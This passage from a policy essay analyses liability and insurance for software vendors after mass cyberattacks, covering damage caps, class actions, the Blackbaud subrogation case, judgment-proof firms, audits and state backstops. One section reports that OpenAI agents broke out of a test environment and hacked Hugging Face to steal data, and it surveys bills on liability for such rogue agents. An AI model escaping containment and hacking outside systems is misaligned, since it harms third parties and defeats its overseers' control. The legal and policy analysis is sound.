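Only the fixed sum paid to everybody makes it cheaper for a vendor to be careful than careless. A cap on damages would have to reach €10m to have the same effect, so a cap of 15% of revenue works only for vendors with more than about €67m in revenue. A percentage cap therefore protects small vendors most. But a company with €20m in revenue might not survive a €15m bill, and the total could become enormous if everybody whose data leaked received a fixed sum. Legislators could reserve the full sum for customers and set a much lower one for other people.

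Restricting lawsuits to customers would not reduce the total damages here, because all 10,000 victims are customers. There is also no good evidence that caps on damages are harmless. One study that Musser cites found that caps in medical cases attracted more doctors only to rural areas. Another found that caps in Texas made patients less safe without attracting more doctors.

A regulator could sue in place of the victims, which would avoid the race to court and the problem of victims who never claim. Musser thinks percentage caps suit fines because only a few authorities can impose them. A €15m penalty would put the same pressure on the vendor as the fixed sums paid to everybody, and the regulator could pass the money on. But if the regulator acted after only half of the attacks, the vendor's expected cost would fall to €1.5m a year, and the vendor would save money by being careless.

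Musser would prefer to let a vendor move all claims into one compulsory class action once its liability passes a set limit. No customer could opt out, and the court would divide a fixed fund among them. Suppose an airline lost another €50m in the same attack. It would get half of the €3m fund and the smaller customers €150 each, whereas in separate lawsuits the airline might collect first and leave the others nothing. Musser bases the fund on yearly profits, but many software companies make none, so revenue would be a safer basis. As the example shows, 15% of revenue would still be too little to deter a small vendor.

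### Liability for AI companies

In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to steal data. Other AI companies have since disclosed hacks by their own models. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply to these incidents because prosecutors must prove intent, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to commit a crime. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official who would not bring charges under the current law. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju thinks a company can no longer plead ignorance after several such incidents.

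The bill that Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October would change that law. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), people who run AI agents would face criminal and civil liability if they recklessly let the agents cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm would go further and make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

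The developer's knowledge should be easy to prove, since AI companies publish tests of how well their models hack. Cases would depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. The bill may not cover a model that only writes the exploit, as in the dental case, because the bill's terms concern agents. It would also do little about an open-weight model from a company outside the United States, or a copy whose safeguards a criminal has removed.

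In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026), Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, asks AI companies to propose a realistic legal framework for what their agents do. He treats criminals' use of AI and companies' loss of control over it as separate problems, and considers accountability for agents central to the second. He finds very little evidence so far that criminals have used AI to damaging effect, which is consistent with Lbath and colleagues' data.

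When an AI agent hacks somebody on its own, holding the AI company liable complements vendor liability, because the victim then has a solvent defendant in place of a missing criminal. AI company liability could still reduce the share of blame assigned to vendors. Suppose the jury in the dental case raised the AI company's share from 5% to 15% and cut the vendor's from 25% to 15%. Under several liability, the vendor's share would then be below the 20% at which taking care is worth the cost. Under joint liability, the vendor would still bear 65% of the loss after the others had reimbursed it for their shares.

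The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue hackers but bars claims under the act for negligent software design. Unless Congress changes that too, AI companies could be liable under the act for an attack while the vendor that left the flaw open would not be. Heavy liability might also lead AI companies to refuse the security work that vendors need from their models.

A bill on AI agents should therefore state that an AI developer's liability does not reduce what the vendor owes the victim, and let the two companies settle their shares. Even a perfect rule for AI companies would not fix the flaw in the booking program, and a criminal using a different model could still exploit it.

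## Using insurance to price and back the liability

A court can order a vendor to pay for the damage from a mass attack, but a small vendor won't have the money unless it is insured. Insurance can also turn the risk of a judgment into a yearly premium, which gives the vendor a steady reason to take care if insurers charge careless firms more.

### Two policies for one attack

The customer and the vendor buy different insurance. A customer such as a dental practice would buy a cyber policy, which pays for the practice's own losses after an attack, including lost income and the cost of investigators and lawyers, and usually for claims its patients bring. A vendor would buy technology errors and omissions insurance (Tech E&O), which pays outsiders' claims when the vendor's product or service fails. Biczók and colleagues report that these policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing, acts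 of war and the vendor's cost of recalling or correcting its own work.

Insurers' payments to small and medium-sized firms average close to 70% of an incident's cost, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report from the Geneva Association, an insurers' group. At that rate, the practice's insurer would pay $140,000 of the $200,000 the attack cost, and the practice would bear the other $60,000. The insurer can then pursue the vendor. In this example, the vendor's own policy makes it pay the first $25,000 of any claim.

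| Who finally pays | The licence caps damages at $6,000 | The vendor owes the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| Practice and its insurer | $194,000 | Nothing |
| Vendor | $6,000 | $25,000 |
| Vendor's insurer | Nothing | $175,000 |

While the cap holds, the vendor's insurer has almost nothing at stake and little reason to ask how the vendor tests its code.

Old flaws can also fall outside the vendor's insurance. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains that errors and omissions policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, but may exclude conduct before a set retroactive date. If a criminal used a flaw that a vendor's programmers wrote 15 years ago, the insurer could argue that they made the mistake before that date.

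### When the customer's insurer sues

An insurer that has paid a claim takes over the customer's right to sue, which lawyers call subrogation. The clearest software case began in 2020, when criminals spent months inside the systems of Blackbaud, a company that stores donor records for schools and charities. Insurers paid about $2.2 million to 97 Blackbaud customers, mainly for investigating the breach and notifying donors, then sued the company.

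A Delaware judge dismissed the insurers' suit against Blackbaud twice, the second time in 2025, objecting that the insurers had combined the customers' claims without setting out the facts of each. The state's Supreme Court reversed that decision on 13 February 2026, in *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc* (Seitz, 2026). The customers had signed identical contracts promising commercially reasonable security, and the insurers alleged the same failures towards all of them, including unpatched old servers and unencrypted data.

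The average payment was about $22,000, which would hardly justify a lawsuit by one school. By combining the claims, insurers can sue over losses that victims would otherwise absorb. Biczók and colleagues note that some writers expect insurers to hold vendors accountable this way if regulators support them.

The insurers have not yet recovered anything through this ruling. They did not appeal the dismissal of their negligence claims, and Blackbaud can still argue that its contracts limit what it owes. Insurance Business' *Court dismisses insurers' breach claims against Blackbaud over 2020 cyberattack* reports that the trial judge never decided whether the contracts barred customers from transferring their claims. The case also depends on a security promise that many software licences lack, and on a break-in that began with a customer's password.

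Even with a strong right to sue, insurers could recover only the losses they had paid. Suppose they cover 70% of each insured customer's loss and recover all of that payment from a careless vendor, while nobody else sues. Under negligence, taking care becomes worthwhile for the vendor in the two-vendor example once it bears 20% of the harm, so insured customers would have to suffer at least 29% of the harm for insurers' claims to reach that threshold. Pain and Romanosky describe uptake of cyber insurance among smaller firms as low.

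Insurers' interests can also differ from their policyholders'. Emily Garrison, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle for Cyber Incident Recovery* (2026), worries that an insurer might care more about its total recovery than about one policyholder's. An insurer that covers both a vendor and the vendor's customers would gain little by suing the vendor, because it might pay the damages itself. Vendors could also ask customers to waive their insurers' right to sue, as commercial landlords often do with tenants, so a liability statute should void such waivers.

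### Vendors with too little to lose

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what a court awards. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell argued that such a firm takes too little care and runs too many risks because it ignores the part of any harm that it could not pay for. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, since part of the premium would protect its victims rather than the firm.

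Suppose each vendor in the two-vendor example has €10m of assets. A mass attack still causes €50m of harm, but under strict liability neither vendor can lose more than €10m. The careless vendor expects to lose €2m a year (20% of €10m) and the careful one €0.5m (5%). Carelessness therefore adds only €1.5m a year to a vendor's expected losses, less than the €2m it saves. Care saves money only if the vendor has at least about €13.3m to lose (€2m divided by the 15-point difference in risk).

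Under negligence, a careful vendor owes nothing, so taking care breaks even when the vendor has €10m at stake. Shavell reached the same general result, that negligence still gives some firms a reason to take care when they are too poor for strict liability to do so.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, but its effect depends on whether the premium reflects the vendor's care, as these figures for strict liability show. The figures exclude insurers' expenses.

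| Insurance for a vendor with €10m of assets | Extra yearly cost of being careless |
|---|---|
| None | €1.5m |
| €10m policy, same premium for everybody | €1.5m |
| €10m policy, premium matched to risk | €3m |
| €50m policy, same premium for everybody | Nothing |
| €50m policy, premium matched to risk | €7.5m |

Care costs the vendor €2m, so it is worthwhile only under the policies with premiums matched to the vendor's care. A €50m policy at a flat price gives the vendor less incentive to take care than no insurance, because its own assets are no longer at risk. Shavell's 2005 article on compulsory insurance likewise found that such insurance works well when insurers can observe how careful a policyholder is, and can weaken the incentive to take care when they can't.

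The main objection to compulsory insurance is that it would shut out small firms. Claims amounted to 53% of US cyber premiums in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). At that ratio, even the careful vendor would pay about €4.7m a year for €50m of cover. Its yearly revenue is €20m, so it would probably have to close or sell to a larger rival. A €10m policy would cost it about €0.9m a year and, if insurers matched premiums to risk, would still give it a financial reason to take care. But victims of a €50m attack could then collect at most €20m.

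Insurers may also refuse to cover new vendors because they have no track record. Many American states divide drivers whom no insurer wants among all the insurers in the market, and a software scheme would need something similar. Otherwise insurers would decide who may sell software, which is a lot of power to give them before knowing how well they judge security.

### Whether insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones

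Existing policy limits are about the right size, but pricing is weaker. Biczók and colleagues found insurers offering medium-sized and large companies $5 million to $10 million of Tech E&O cover.

The best evidence on pricing is a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, summarised by Pain and Romanosky. Ning combined records from one of the largest insurance brokers with data on US firms' cyber incidents and with security scores, which outside companies calculate by scanning a firm's systems. Riskier firms were more likely to buy insurance between 2019 and 2022, but their scores made no meaningful difference to their premiums. Insurers controlled their exposure mainly by limiting cover, especially for large firms, and relied on questionnaires filled in by applicants to decide whom to accept. Ning found no sign that firms became less secure after buying insurance.

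Other evidence suggests that insurers do raise security standards, but through conditions for coverage rather than prices. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, 76% of companies had spent more on security to apply for cyber insurance. Sophos sells security products, so it had an interest in that result, and higher spending doesn't prove that fewer attacks succeed. In a firmer example, Allianz refused to insure an airport, partly because staff could log in remotely with only a password. A minimum requirement like this can exclude the worst applicants, but it gives those who already meet it no reason to improve further.

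*Insurance and enterprise*, a study based on industry interviews, argues that insurers support business rather than security for its own sake. It highlights how they reduce losses after an attack, for instance by organising the response.

These studies cover firms that use software. Vendors are probably harder to assess, because an outside scan can show that a dental practice runs an old server but not whether a vendor's programmers checked their code for a flaw. An insurer would need the vendor's scan results and list of unfixed flaws, and would have to refuse cover to vendors that withheld them. Competition makes that hard, since a vendor can go to an insurer that asks for less. Insurance Business' *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* cites the broker Lockton's finding that average premiums fell by about 11% in 2025 while attacks became more frequent and more costly.

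### What insurers changed after AI-built exploits

Some insurers already penalise slow patching. Under an optional clause described in Chubb's *Widespread Events* (2021), customers have 45 days to install the fix for a publicly listed flaw. After that, the customer bears part of any loss, and its share rises at 90, 180 and 365 days.

Chubb set that grace period when exploits usually took weeks rather than hours to develop. The insurer now carries the whole risk during the weeks when many of its customers are exposed. Shortening the period would push customers to patch sooner, and it would also reduce what insurers pay out and therefore what they can claim from the vendor.

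Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 led insurers to review their terms before their prices. *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) reported that their first response centred on policy wording and exclusions. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, found no clear evidence that insurers were seeking exclusions specific to AI. It explains that cover under most policies depends on whether an incident happened, not on the attacker's method. The two accounts may partly concern different risks, because the law firm Fenwick describes insurers narrowing cover for AI-related losses more broadly.

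Insurance cover is less certain when an AI agent breaks in without a criminal directing it. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that such agents raise new doubts about what counts as a hack. According to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026), researchers at RAND read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most did not mention losses from AI. Policyholders may not learn whether such losses are covered until they make a claim.

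Insurance Business' *How Anthropic’s Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears* reports that insurers increasingly want real-time proof of security measures instead of self-reported answers. If they required the same proof from software vendors, they would have much of the evidence needed to match premiums to each vendor's risk.

Prices had not caught up by the summer. US cyber insurers cut them in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) explains that premiums always lag behind the cost of claims. That lag is reasonable while attack records show no acceleration. But insurers normally set prices for a year, and *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), by the cyber risk modeling company CyberCube, treats a sudden change within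 that year as the danger. In November the cyber insurer Coalition warned that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums (Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*).

### Audits that insurers could use

Biczók and colleagues propose giving insurers the missing information through a process audit of how the vendor develops software and a product audit of the program and its components. Both would generally be voluntary, although lawmakers could require a minimum product audit.

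A vendor that passed both audits would have its liability capped or waived, while one that passed only the product audit might owe customers a large share of their losses. Software that failed the product audit should not go on sale. Certified programs and components would enter a clearing house so other vendors could build on parts an auditor had tested. The US Commerce Department would run the system, and insurers would base premiums on the certificates, customer complaints and the vendor's speed in releasing fixes.

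They test the idea on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. One part of the program expected 21 pieces of data and another supplied 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch, and the company sent the update to all its customers at once. Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost an estimated $5.4 billion.

Under the proposal, CrowdStrike could not have sold the program without passing the product audit, and would have faced full liability if it had skipped the process audit. Biczók and colleagues argue that this would have made testing worth the money. They doubt that the market alone gives enough incentive, because CrowdStrike's share price fell 44% in the weeks after the outage but had almost recovered two months later.

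The process audit is the more convincing half of this scenario, because an auditor could easily have noticed that CrowdStrike did not release updates in stages. A product audit might have missed the fault, which arrived in a configuration file long after any audit of the main program. Biczók and colleagues accept that certified software would need quick automatic retesting and that audits could become another checklist. If CrowdStrike had passed both audits and the fault had still occurred, its customers would have had a capped claim or none, much as many do now.

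Voluntary audits also appeal least to the vendors that most need them. American vendors can already limit their liability in a licence, so the reward has little value until the law removes that option. Even then, the vendor with €10m of assets expects to lose only €2m a year by being careless. Taking care would cost it €2m plus the audit fee, so it would skip the audit. Compulsory insurance would change that choice if insurers charged unaudited vendors much more.

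### One flaw and thousands of claims

Even an insurer that judged every vendor correctly could go bankrupt after a single attack. Suppose it covers 10,000 dental practices for $50,000 each, and each practice has a 2% chance of being attacked in a given year. The insurer expects $10 million in claims a year. If the attacks are unrelated, about 200 practices claim in a typical year and rarely more than 240, so $12 million in premiums is nearly always enough.

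Now suppose all the practices use the same booking program and one exploit reaches them all. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $500 million in the other. It has to keep that $500 million available. If investors wanted 8% a year for providing it, the cost would be $40 million a year, four times the expected claims.

Insurers respond by covering less. Chubb applies separate limits and deductibles to "widespread events", including attacks through a severe flaw in popular software, because losses from one such attack could exceed what the whole industry can insure. Pain and Romanosky report that cyber policies often have low limits and exclude acts of war and failures of power or telecoms networks. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident that lasted days, yet insurers were expected to cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's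 losses. Covering those losses in full would have cost about a third of global cyber premiums in 2025, which *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) puts at more than $16 billion.

Low insurance limits for mass attacks weaken vendor liability in two ways. Customers' insurers pay out less, so they have less to claim from the vendor. If the vendor's own policy has the same limits, the vendor also cannot pay the damages from the kind of attack the law is meant to deter.

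Some in the industry therefore want governments to cover the largest losses. According to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, a study by the reinsurer and the London School of Economics says that extreme accumulations of cyber losses exceed what private insurers can carry. Reinsurers would benefit from government help, but the arithmetic supports their claim. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that hit many firms at once. The proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which nuclear plant owners buy private insurance and then contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers.

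A state backstop can support vendor liability if it covers only losses above a high enough threshold. In the two-vendor example, under strict liability, the state could pay the last €36.7m of a mass attack's losses without making carelessness profitable, as long as the vendor, or an insurer that charges it according to risk, bears the first €13.3m. If the state paid everything above €5m, carelessness would cost the vendor only €0.75m a year and save it €2m.

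The state should also charge for this protection. Congress has backed terrorism insurance since 2002 without charging insurers in advance. A free backstop for software would give the largest subsidy to the programs whose failure would do the most damage. Like a private insurer, the state could take over the victims' claims and recover its money from any vendor that had shipped a banned flaw.
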